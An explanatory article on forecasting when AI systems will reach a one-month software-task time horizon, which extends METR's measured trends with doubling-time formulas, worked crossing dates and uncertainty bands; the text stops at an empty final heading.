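# Forecasting when AI will reach a capability threshold by extending measured trends, and updating on new model results

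## What a trend forecast of AI capability is made of

Trend extrapolation is one of the main methods of forecasting AI progress. A forecaster fits a curve to test results from successive AI models, then extends it to estimate when it will reach a chosen level. The best-known example comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that tests AI systems. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) found that the length of software tasks the best models could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The paper calculated that, if this trend continues, AI systems will reach a 50% success rate on software tasks that take a skilled person a month between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

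A trend forecast has five parts. The indicator is the measured quantity whose trend the forecaster extends, here the length of task that a model can complete. The dated results come from 12 frontier models (those among the most capable of their time), each plotted at the date its developer announced it. The fitted curve, here an exponential, runs through those points. The threshold is the value that the forecaster wants to know when the indicator will reach. Kwa and colleagues chose 167 hours, roughly the working hours in a month. The crossing date is when the extended curve reaches the threshold. It depends on the forecaster's choice of indicator, models, type of curve and threshold.

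### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's indicator is the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. To measure it, Kwa and colleagues first assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that take a human from one second to 30 hours. A three-second task is to say which of four files is a shell script. A 56-minute task is to write a program that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules from examples. An eight-hour task is to make a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster.

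METR timed skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, as they attempted the tasks without prior knowledge of the project. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, an average taken on logarithms so that one very slow attempt does not dominate. The study used more than 800 timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. METR estimated the lengths of 21 tasks for which no human time was available.

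Each model then attempts the same tasks, about eight times each in the original study, inside a scaffold, which is software that lets the model use tools and run commands. METR scores every attempt as a success or a failure. Success rates fall as tasks get longer, and METR describes the fall with a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs between 0 and 1:

$$p_{\text{success}} = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

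Here $t$ is the human time for the task, and the fit estimates $h$ and $\beta$ for each model. When $t$ equals $h$, the bracket is zero and the formula gives one half, so $h$ is the 50% horizon. The value of $\beta$ sets how steeply success drops with task length. If $\beta$ is 1 and the logarithms are natural, the formula simplifies to $h/(h+t)$. A model with a one-hour horizon would then have an 80% chance of success on a 15-minute task and a 20% chance on a four-hour one. Measured values of $\beta$ are close to 1. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which implies a $\beta$ between about 0.8 and 1.

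"Half the time" is an average over tasks, and a model's success rate varies a lot between them. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon METR then estimated at 2 hours 17 minutes. GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

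### What the figure does not mean

The hours in a time horizon are the time a task takes a human, used as a measure of its difficulty. A 16-hour horizon therefore does not mean that a model can work unattended for 16 hours, and a model that succeeds is typically several times faster than the person was. Many short tasks do not add up to a long horizon. METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since a thousand people could each do one.

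People also can't safely hand over all work shorter than the horizon, because some work is only worth automating at a success rate of 98% or more, as one of the paper's main authors noted in a list of cautions that METR published nine months after it. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus likewise called 50% a low bar, and he complained that the chart covers only software tasks. METR accepts both points. It doesn't publish a 99% horizon because it can't measure one. The same author estimates that measuring one would take around 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty.

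METR's task times come from professionals who are new to the project, as a freelancer or new hire would be. When Kwa and colleagues tested some of METR's internal coding tasks, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The "month" in the opening forecast is therefore a month of work for a newcomer, and someone who knows the project might need much less time. Whether a horizon on such tasks translates into ability in real jobs is a separate dispute.

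### Doubling times and the logarithmic scale

If the horizon grows exponentially, it doubles in a fixed time $T$, the doubling time:

$$H(t) = H_0 \cdot 2^{t/T} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \log_2 H(t) = \log_2 H_0 + \frac{t}{T}$$

Here $t$ is the time since some starting date and $H_0$ is the horizon on that date. On an ordinary chart, the left-hand formula looks flat for years and then shoots up. A logarithmic axis spaces values by their ratio, so the step from 1 minute to 2 is as tall as the step from 8 hours to 16. On this axis, steady doubling is a straight line with slope $1/T$, and fitting the trend means finding the best straight line through the logarithms of the horizons. Kwa and colleagues did this by ordinary least squares and got a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

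The table lists some of the record-setting models since GPT-4. The values up to Claude Opus 4.5 come from Time Horizon 1.1, which METR released in January 2026 with the set of tasks enlarged to 228. These values predate METR's correction of a curve-fitting mistake on 3 March 2026. For Claude Opus 4.6, the table uses the corrected figure, which Timothy B. Lee reported a month later in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026). For Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added in May, the interval comes from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a summary of press coverage.

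| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval | March 2026 correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes | before |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32–106 minutes | before |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74–201 minutes | before |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117–480 minutes | before |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170–729 minutes | before |
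| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5–66 hours | after |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | early 2026 | at least 16 hours | 8.5–55 hours | after |

The last two rows are less reliable than the others. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks METR had, which left little evidence for an upper bound on its time horizon, and only 5 of the 228 tasks take humans 16 hours or more. METR labels any estimate above 16 hours on this task set unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later METR update, which adds far longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

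From GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon grew by a factor of 91 in 32 months, or about six and a half doublings at one every five months or so. METR's fitted line, which also uses the frontier models in between, gives a doubling time of 131 days for the period since 2023 (interval 107 to 161). A line starting in 2024 gives 89 days, and one starting in 2019, with older measurements for the earliest models, gives 196 days. All three fitted figures come from the January release, so the correction affects them too. The fastest rate is more than twice the slowest, and the data alone don't determine which period a forecaster should extend.

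Over any fixed period, though, the slope is better known than the height of the line. Suppose METR's tasks are easy for their length, so that every model's horizon is measured at twice its true length. On the logarithmic axis, every point moves up by the same amount and the slope does not change. Kwa and colleagues relied on this when they said they trusted the trend more than any single model's horizon.

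The original method treats METR's human times as exact. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) treated them as uncertain, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were less certain. A systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting failed human attempts raised them by 28 to 47%. An error that grows with task length could still change the slope, for example if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people. ErnestScribbler lacked the data to check for this. The concern is reasonable because METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in its January set.

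Equal distances on the axis stand for equal multiples of human time, which need not be equal steps in difficulty for a model. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AIs on 228 tasks, replacing METR's straight-line relation between difficulty and log time with a flexible curve. Difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes, and outside that range it rose roughly in a straight line. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The models in the table crossed the 2-to-30-minute range between early 2023 and early 2025, so some of the growth in those years may have required little gain in ability.

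### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The other indicator that forecasters often extend is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one score. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. It gives each model a capability $C$ and each benchmark a difficulty $D$ and a slope $\alpha$, and assumes that the model's result on the benchmark is $\sigma(\alpha(C-D))$. Fitting these numbers together to 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 benchmarks puts all the models on one scale, even those that were never tested on the same benchmark. The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary, so a score is meaningful only in comparison with others. Jaeho Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports scores of 166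 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

Capability on this scale has risen by roughly equal amounts each year, with no logarithm needed. Ho and colleagues found that it tracks the logarithm of METR's horizon fairly closely ($R^2$ of 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect fit). In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam estimates that each doubling of the 80% horizon corresponds to about five ECI points, though he thinks that horizons inferred this way far exceed what AI manages in real research work. Epoch estimates that the ECI has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, as reported by the Russian technology site iXBT in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Together those numbers imply that the horizon doubles every four months or a little more, close to METR's 131 days.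 The agreement is weaker support than it looks, since the five-point figure comes from models that METR measured.

### Two questions, and what kind of answer a trend gives

A forecaster can fix a value and estimate when the trend will reach it, as Kwa and colleagues did with 167 hours, or fix a date and estimate the trend's value then, as Ho and colleagues did for October 2028. At the rate Ho and colleagues measured, 0.55 units a year (on the paper's own scale, which Epoch later stretched for the ECI), the trend rises about 1.65 units in three years, or three times the jump from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. A curve that levels off still has a value on every date, but it may never reach the threshold, in which case there is no arrival date to forecast.

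A projection is what follows if stated assumptions hold, such as that the trend continues, while a prediction is what the forecaster believes will happen, allowing for the chance that those assumptions fail. Ho and colleagues gave a projection, and called it naive because it ignores whatever drives the trend and might slow it down. The span from mid-2028 to mid-2031 is also a projection, because it doesn't account for Kwa and colleagues' warnings that the trend could change and that their tasks might not represent real work.

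## Computing a crossing date from a fitted trend

On a logarithmic axis steady doubling is a straight line, so computing a crossing date means finding where that line reaches a certain height. Let $H_0$ be the horizon on a starting date $t_0$, let $T$ be the doubling time and let $H^*$ be the threshold. The line rises by one doubling every $T$ days, and it has to rise by $\log_2 H^* - \log_2 H_0$ doublings in all. The crossing date $t^*$ is therefore

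$$t^* = t_0 + T \cdot \log_2\frac{H^*}{H_0}$$

The logarithm is the number of doublings remaining, and multiplying it by the doubling time gives the wait in days. For an indicator that rises by the same amount each year, such as the ECI, the wait in years is the gap in points divided by the points gained per year. At 14 points a year, a score of 180 would come one year after a score of 166.

### From five hours to a working month

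Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released on 24 November 2025, has a 50% horizon of 320 minutes in METR's January 2026 figures. A working month of 167 hours is 10,020 minutes, or 31.3 times as long. Since $\log_2 31.3 \approx 4.97$, the horizon has to double about five times to reach a working month.

The table applies the formula to each of METR's three January doubling times, once for the working month and once for 16 hours, the longest time horizon that METR's task set can measure reliably.

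| Models in the fit | Doubling time | Wait for 167 hours | Crossing date, 167 hours | Crossing date, 16 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| since 2019 | 196.5 days | 976 days | late July 2028 | start of October 2026 |
| since 2023 | 130.8 days | 650 days | early September 2027 | mid-June 2026 |
| since 2024 | 88.6 days | 440 days | early February 2027 | mid-April 2026 |

The starting model and the threshold are the same in every row. The choice of slope alone moves the date by almost 18 months.

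Two measurements from 2026 give a first check on the three slopes. Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, when the slopes give horizons of about 7, 8 and 9.6 hours. METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours. METR added Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more, on 8 May 2026, when only the since-2024 slope had reached 16 hours. The intervals are too wide for these two results to rule out any of the slopes.

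The fastest slope looks worse by late November 2026, when it gives about 93 hours, compared with 37 for the since-2023 slope and 19 for the since-2019 slope. Naam cites an estimate by Benjamin Todd, founder of the non-profit 80,000 Hours, that the best available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours, presumably at 50% success. This is only weak evidence for the since-2023 slope and a crossing date in the second half of 2027, because Todd inferred the figure from Anthropic's internal capability index rather than measuring it on tasks.

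### How errors in the inputs move the date

If METR's tasks overstate the models' abilities and the true horizon of Opus 4.5 was 160 minutes, the threshold would be one more doubling away. The crossing date would then come three months later on the fastest slope and six and a half months later on the slowest. Even a tenfold overestimate would add only 3.3 doublings, or about 1.8 years on the slowest slope. This is why Kwa and colleagues could claim that, even if their absolute measurements are wrong by a factor of ten, the trend leads to AI agents doing days or weeks of software work within a decade. An error in the threshold has the same effect. If the right figure for a month of work is 334 hours, the crossing date comes one doubling time later.

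The wait until the trend crosses the threshold is the number of doublings left times the doubling time. With five doublings to go, each extra day of doubling time delays the crossing by five days, and a doubling time twice as long doubles the wait.

The distance to the threshold determines whether error in the slope or in the starting value matters more. METR's 95% interval for the since-2023 doubling time runs from 107 to 161 days, which puts the crossing date for a working-month horizon between May 2027 and early February 2028. Its interval for the horizon of Opus 4.5, 170 to 729 minutes, gives a range from early April 2027 to the start of January 2028 with the slope held fixed. Both ranges are about nine months wide, so the two errors matter about equally at this distance. For a threshold ten doublings away, which is nearly three years of human working time, the uncertainty from the slope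 grows to 18 months, while the uncertainty from the starting value remains nine months.

### METR's forecast of March 2025

The one-month threshold comes from METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, first published in March 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was then among the best models, with a horizon of about 50 minutes. A working month was 7.65 doublings away, and at 207 days per doubling the formula gives June 2029.

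Kwa and colleagues got nearly the same date from the fitted line. Their central estimate was mid-2029, and resampling their data gave an 80% interval about two years wide. The paper's introduction says the interval ends in mid-2031, but its discussion says mid-2030, which fits the stated width better.

Kwa and colleagues chose a month for two reasons. First, Richard Ngo, who had earlier proposed classifying AI systems by the length of task on which they outperform people, had written that a system that outperforms most experts who are given a month would also surpass humans at founding startups and making scientific discoveries. Second, a new employee starts to be useful after roughly a month. Kwa and colleagues added that they were forecasting a one-month horizon on software tasks, which is a weaker claim than Ngo's.

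They also ran the calculation using only models from 2024 and 2025. The trend over those years was faster, and it gave a 50% chance that the crossing would fall in late 2026 or 2027. They had little confidence in this version because the period included only seven frontier models.

Some readers thought both versions were too slow because they expected superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before. The paper mentions that a fully general AI could have an infinite horizon, which an exponential trend never reaches, but it does not extrapolate an accelerating curve. One author explained in an online discussion that the result would depend heavily on prior assumptions, such as whether each doubling is 10% or 20% faster than the last, and that this was too speculative for an academic paper. He added that the dates from the two straight lines, 2027 and 2029–2030,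 already roughly covered the team's uncertainty.

### Starting from the newest model or from the line

The worked example starts from a model, Opus 4.5, while METR's 2025 forecast started from the fitted line. The two approaches can give very different dates. Kwa and colleagues' line crosses 167 hours in mid-2029. Extended backwards at 207 days per doubling, it gives about two hours on the day Opus 4.5 came out, but METR measured more than five hours for that model. Starting from Opus 4.5 and using the since-2019 trend, whose doubling time is slightly shorter, gives July 2028, about 11 months earlier. The shorter doubling time accounts for less than two of those months, and the higher starting point for the rest.

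A forecaster who extrapolates from the newest model assumes that its lead over the trend is permanent, while one who extrapolates from the fitted line treats that lead as noise that later models won't share.

Starting from the fitted line is reasonable when the newest result is a single surprise. One measurement is noisy, and a forecast that starts from the newest one jumps with every release. If the example started from Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, the since-2019 date would move from July 2028 to February 2028 with no change in slope. The line averages out errors specific to one model, but not errors that all the models share, such as those from a task set that is too easy.

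The line becomes less credible when successive models land on the same side of it. By the same back-calculation, o3 was at about 2 times the value of METR's 2025 line, GPT-5 at 2.5 times, Opus 4.5 at 2.6 times and Opus 4.6 at 4.6 times. These ratios are rough, partly because METR changed its tasks in between. But if a one-off jump had been followed by growth at the old pace, the ratio would have stayed about constant. A growing ratio suggests that the line is too flat, and that a forecaster who keeps its slope will predict too late a date from either starting point. A line fitted only to recent models passes closer to all of them, so the forecast depends less on the starting point and more on which models are included in the fit.

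### How far back the fit should go

The argument for a long fitting window is mostly statistical. If $n$ models are spread evenly over a window of length $L$, and their results scatter independently around the line by a typical distance $\sigma$, the standard error of the slope is roughly

$$\frac{\sigma}{L}\sqrt{\frac{12}{n}}$$

Halving the window halves $L$ and also removes half the models, so the error grows by a factor of about 2.8. METR's since-2019 fit covers almost seven years, while its since-2024 fit covers less than two. Of the 14 models METR re-measured, 11 were state-of-the-art, and some of those date from 2023, so the 88.6-day doubling time is based on fewer than 11 points. METR gives no interval for it.

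The short fits also proved more sensitive to the choice of tasks. When METR enlarged its task set in January 2026, the since-2019 doubling time stayed at 196 days, but the since-2023 figure fell from 165 days to 131 and the since-2024 figure fell from 109 to 89. From the same starting point, the change in the since-2023 figure moves the forecast date for a time horizon of one working month almost six months earlier, though no model had improved. The since-2019 figure was stable partly because METR reused its old measurements of GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

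Trends fitted to a single year of data are even less reliable. Kwa and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 143 days from models released in 2024. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated about 185 days for the same year and about 135 days for the first part of 2025. Over five doublings, the two estimates for 2024 give crossing dates about seven months apart.

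The argument for a short window is that a trend continues only if its causes do, and the causes have changed since 2019. Fitting a long window can give a precise estimate of a rate that no longer applies. Cotra, who now works at METR, describes a forecast that went wrong this way in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). In January 2026, the long-run trend implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. She allowed for some acceleration and made 24 hours her median. A few weeks later, Opus 4.6 was at about 12 hours, so reaching her median would take only one doubling in the remaining ten months. She doesn't take the 12 hours literally, but she concluded that her forecast had been much too conservative.

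The causes of the recent pace may not last either. The essay *METR Time Horizons* attributes much of the pace since 2024 to a scale-up of reinforcement learning, a training stage that rewards a model for successful attempts at a task. While this stage took up a small share of a company's computing budget, the company could multiply it several times at little extra cost. Once the share is sizable, the stage can grow only as fast as the budget. The essay estimates that the rapid scale-up had little more than a year left and that the horizon would return to a seven-month doubling time in 2026 or 2027. If so, the slope since 2024 reflects a temporary phase, and a forecaster shouldn't extend it for long.

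The formula can account for such a slowdown if it is applied separately to the periods before and after the change. If the horizon grows from Opus 4.5's level at the since-2023 rate until the end of 2026 and at the since-2019 rate after that, the first period contains 3.07 of the 4.97 doublings. The remaining 1.9 take 372 days, so the crossing date is early January 2028. That is only four months later than with no slowdown, because most of the doublings happen before the rate changes. The delay would be much longer for a more distant threshold.

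Reinforcement learning may not explain so much of the steep slope since 2024. Greenblatt had thought that scaling it up might bring the horizon to 8 hours by August 2025, but progress that year was only somewhat faster than before, without any very large jump. Part of the slope may instead come from the easy stretch that Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes, which models were still crossing in 2024. This is also a reason to expect slower growth than the slope since 2024 implies, but it is unrelated to computing budgets.

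The slowdown had not clearly appeared by November 2026. Newsroom America reports that METR's newest results still show exponential growth on some capabilities, though models are weaker on tasks that need judgment. More direct evidence comes from a METR team that worked with Anthropic's internal data from August to October. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. If that held for the whole field, even the trend fitted to data since 2024 would be too slow. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress in the next 12 months, but was not confident about this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic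 redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning well.

How long the faster pace lasts depends on its cause, which is disputed. METR attributed around 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, with a lot of uncertainty, but was sure that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. Naam points out that some of Anthropic's gain came from catching up with its competitors, and he cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. If spending is the main cause, the recent slope should hold only while budgets keep growing at the recent rate. If the main cause is AI assistance, even a trend fitted to a short recent window may give a date that is too late.

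## Putting probabilities and an uncertainty band around the date

The since-2023 trend reaches a working-month horizon in early September 2027, but that date is a single estimate based on uncertain inputs. To estimate the probability of reaching that horizon by a given date, a forecaster has to estimate how far off each input could be and combine the errors.

### Where the error comes from

Some of the error comes from measuring each model. In a March 2026 analysis of its own method, METR names the choice of tasks as the main source of uncertainty. About 230 tasks have to cover the range from one second of human work to more than 20 hours, and a different sample could often halve or double a model's measured horizon. Fitting other reasonable curves for how success falls with task length lowers the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%. Correcting for noise in the human times might lower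 the best models' horizons by around 30%, although METR could not rule out any reduction from 0 to 60%.

These errors are asymmetric because most of the alternative models lower the recent horizons. A 35% cut is 0.62 of a doubling, which delays a crossing by about 81 days at the growth rate since 2023. The modelling corrections affect the newest AI models most, so they would also flatten the trend.

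The trend's slope is also uncertain. METR (2026) gives an interval for the doubling time since 2023 that corresponds to 2.3 to 3.4 doublings a year.

Individual models also scatter around the trend. One company may release a model early in its development, and another may train a model that happens to be unusually good at software. This scatter would remain even if the forecaster knew the true trend exactly.

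Finally, the trend may change. Kwa and colleagues expected limits on computing power to slow the growth of horizons somewhat. They also thought AI would probably automate a substantial part of AI research once horizons reached tens of hours, which would shorten the wait for a one-month horizon. Past results contain little information about either change.

Ordinary statistical intervals leave out much of this uncertainty. *Prediction intervals too narrow*, a post on forecasting in general, separates the uncertainty due to random error, estimated parameters, the choice of model and possible changes in the process behind the data. According to the post, the usual interval for a time series counts only the random error. *Prediction Intervals* (Chatfield, 1998) adds that bands are also too narrow because forecasts of new data are often less accurate than the fit to the old data would suggest.

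### A band for the line and a band for the next model

A confidence interval for the trend is a range for the true trend line. A prediction interval is a range for the next model's result, and it is wider because individual results also scatter around that line.

Suppose that 11 models are spread evenly over the fitting window and scatter around the line with a standard deviation of 0.4 doublings. At the end of the window, the standard error of the line is about $2 \times 0.4/\sqrt{11}$, or 0.24 doublings. If the line stands at 8 hours there, its 95% confidence interval runs from 5.8 to 11.1 hours. For a new model released at that point, the two variances add up:

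$$\sqrt{0.24^2 + 0.4^2} \approx 0.47 \text{ doublings}$$

The 95% prediction interval is then 4.2 to 15.1 hours. If a forecaster used the line's 95% interval to predict new models, about 3 in 10 would fall outside it, even if the trend had not changed. Data on hundreds of models would shrink the line's interval almost to nothing, but a new model could still land a factor of 1.7 above or below the line.

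The opposite shortcut is to include the scatter around the trend line but ignore the error in the line itself. Hitchcock's forecasting lecture notes, *STAT 520*, use this method to forecast the average temperature in Dubuque in June 1976. The forecast is 68.3 degrees and the noise has a standard deviation of 3.7, which gives a 95% interval of 61.05 to 75.55. Hitchcock warns that this interval would be correct only if the trend's parameters were known exactly. Ignoring the error in the line matters more for an AI trend fitted to a dozen models and extended by years than it does for June temperatures.

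### The probability of having crossed by a given date

Let $D$ be the number of doublings still to go, $r$ the expected number of doublings a year, and $\sigma_r$ the standard deviation of that rate. Let $\sigma_0$ and $\sigma_s$ be the standard deviations of the starting value and of the scatter, both in doublings. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the probability that the horizon is above the threshold after $t$ years is

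$$P(t) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{rt - D}{\sqrt{\sigma_0^2 + \sigma_s^2 + \sigma_r^2 t^2}}\right)$$

The numerator is the expected logarithm of the horizon minus the logarithm of the threshold, and the denominator is the standard deviation of the forecast at time $t$. The function $\Phi$ converts their ratio into a probability, which is 50% when the ratio is 0 and 90% when the ratio is 1.28.

In the earlier example, the threshold was 4.97 doublings beyond Claude Opus 4.5, and the trend was 2.79 doublings a year. The illustrative standard deviations here are 0.4 for the rate, 0.5 for the starting value and 0.4 for the scatter. They are not estimates, but they are about the right size, since METR's intervals imply roughly 0.3 for the rate and 0.54 for the starting value.

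After two years, the expected rise is 5.58 doublings, which is 0.61 doublings above the threshold. The standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 + 0.16 + 0.64}$, or 1.02 doublings. The expected rise is therefore about 0.6 standard deviations above the threshold, which gives a 72% probability of having crossed it. Repeating this for other dates gives the following curve.

| Date | Probability of having crossed |
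|---|---|
| end of 2026 | 1% |
| end of June 2027 | 28% |
| end of 2027 | 80% |
| end of June 2028 | 97% |

The median date is early September 2027, about 1.8 years after the release of Opus 4.5. The 10th percentile is mid-April 2027 (about 1.4 years after release), and the 90th is mid-March 2028 (about 2.3 years). This forecast does not use results from models released in 2026. Starting from Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon of 12 hours would move the median earlier, to June 2027.

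At the median date, uncertainty in the rate accounts for 55% of the variance, uncertainty in the starting value for 27%, and scatter for 17%. For a threshold ten doublings away, the rate's share rises above 80%.

Treating the errors in the starting point and the slope as independent understates the uncertainty. If METR overestimates the newest model, the error raises the starting point and steepens a trend line fitted to data that includes it. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two errors, the standard deviation at the median date would rise from 0.96 to 1.13 doublings.

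### The late tail, and the chance of "never"

In the example, the 90th percentile is six months after the median, and the 10th is less than five months before it. The asymmetry grows for wider bands. A 95% band runs from 1.2 to 2.65 years, or from about seven months before the median to about ten and a half months after it.

The late tail is longer because the wait is the number of doublings remaining divided by the number of doublings per year. Raising the rate by 0.8 doublings a year, or two standard deviations, shortens the wait from 1.78 years to 1.38, while lowering it by the same amount lengthens the wait to 2.5 years. This asymmetry becomes extreme as the rate approaches zero.

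A trend with a rate of zero or less never reaches the threshold. As the date moves further into the future, the formula's probability approaches $\Phi(r/\sigma_r)$, which is almost exactly 1 in the example because the rate is seven standard deviations above zero. If the standard deviation were 1.5 instead, there would be about a 3% probability of never reaching the threshold.

That 3% would mostly represent horizons that shrink year after year, which is hard to believe of the best available models. A plateau is more plausible, but a normal distribution for the slope doesn't describe one. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a Bayesian re-analysis of METR's results, fitted four curve shapes, including one that levels off. All four fit the data about equally well, but the levelling curve almost never reaches a one-month horizon. If a forecaster assigns some probability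 to a plateau, there is no average crossing date, because some outcomes have no date. The forecast should then consist of percentiles or of probabilities by particular dates.

### Shocks that fade and shocks that last

The formula above treats scatter as temporary, so a model that lands above the line doesn't affect where later models land. In a random walk with drift, by contrast, each period adds an average gain plus a random shock, and the next period starts from wherever the last one ended, so an unusually large gain in one year raises every later value.

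AI progress plausibly includes both temporary and lasting departures from the trend. A model might score well because METR's tasks happen to suit it, and that advantage may disappear with the next model. But if it scores well because its developer found a better training method, other companies can copy the method and later models keep the gain.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how fast errors grow in a random walk. If each period's shock has variance $K^2$, then $\tau$ periods of shocks add up to a variance of $K^2\tau$. The forecaster must also estimate the drift, and an average over $m$ past changes has a variance of $K^2/m$. Extending the drift over $\tau$ periods multiplies its error by $\tau$, and so its variance by $\tau^2$. The total is

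$$\text{forecast variance} = K^2\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right)$$

The first term comes from future shocks, and more data does not reduce it. The second comes from error in the estimated slope and is larger than the first when the forecast reaches further ahead than the data reach back. For a ten-year forecast, the bracket is 10 + 20 with five years of data and 10 + 5 with 20 years. A forecaster who also has to estimate $K$ from few observations should widen the band further. With five observations, this correction doubles the expected squared error relative to the estimated variance.

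Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on the costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, solar modules, chemicals and DNA sequencing. For successive starting points in the past, they estimated the trend from the five latest yearly changes and forecast costs up to 20 years ahead, then compared the resulting 6,391 forecasts with actual costs. The errors grew as the forecasts reached further ahead, much as the formula predicts, but the average squared error was about twice what a plain random walk implied.

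A random walk whose shocks partly carry over into the following year fitted much better. Its uncertainty band was wide enough when Farmer and Lafond set the strength of this carry-over to 0.63, where 0 gives a plain random walk. But they chose that value to match the observed errors, and estimates from the individual technologies averaged only about 0.25, so 0.63 partly corrects for whatever else the model leaves out.

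The historical data used in the test included sudden changes of trend, so its error bands are more realistic than those from a formula that assumes no breaks. But Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 technologies that showed no statistically significant improvement over their whole record. Technologies that improved for a while and then stalled would be more likely to be dropped, so the test probably understates how often trends fail.

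Longer windows also gave better forecasts, up to 16 years, the longest that could be tested well. This is a reason to fit AI trends over a long period too, if the process behind AI progress is as stable as the ones behind these costs.

In the AI example, a shock of 0.66 doublings a year, estimated over the 2.7 years from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5, gives the same slope error as before, 0.4. Replacing the temporary scatter with lasting shocks of this size leaves the median unchanged but widens the 80% band from 11 months to 14, so that it runs from 1.3 to 2.5 years.

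The yearly shocks could be larger than 0.66 doublings. Farmer and Lafond found that faster-improving technologies also had noisier progress. They fitted two curves to this relation, which give yearly shocks of about 1.2 and 2.1 doublings when extended to the growth rate of METR's time horizon. But no technology in their data improved that fast, and their data measured costs rather than time horizons, so this is only a reason to suspect that 0.66 is too low.

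### The first crossing

The formula gives the probability that the horizon is above the threshold on a given date. A noisy series can also cross earlier and fall back, so the probability that it has crossed at least once by that date is higher. Mathematicians call the time of the first crossing the first-passage time.

For a random walk in continuous time, with a known rate $r$ and yearly shocks of size $K$, the first-passage time has this probability density:

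$$f(t) = \frac{D}{K\sqrt{2\pi t^3}}\exp\!\left(-\frac{(D-rt)^2}{2K^2t}\right)$$

The time of the first crossing follows an inverse Gaussian distribution, which has a long late tail even when the forecaster knows the growth rate exactly. With 4.97 doublings to go, growth of 2.79 doublings a year and yearly shocks with a standard deviation of 0.66 doublings, the most likely crossing time is 1.70 years, the median is 1.75 and the average is 1.78. At 1.78 years, the series has a 50% chance of being above the threshold and about a 53.5% chance of having crossed it at least once. The difference is small because the drift is strong compared with the shocks. With weaker drift, the series would spend longer near the threshold and be more likely to cross early.

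Temporary scatter has a similar effect. If companies released four models at about the same time, and models scattered around the trend line with a standard deviation of 0.4 doublings, the best of the four would land 0.41 doublings above the line on average. At 2.79 doublings a year, the first model would cross the threshold almost two months before the line did. METR's line already runs through record-setting models, so it includes some of this advantage, and moving the forecast a full two months earlier would count part of it twice.

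The first crossing is usually the relevant date for the best available AI, since releasing a weaker model later doesn't make the best one worse. But a forecaster should specify whether they are predicting when a model's true ability will cross the threshold or when a published estimate will. A model whose true horizon is 120 hours could get an estimate of 170 hours from a favourable sample of tasks. A forecast of published estimates should count crossings caused by such errors, but a forecast of actual ability should not.

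### METR's 10,000 perturbations

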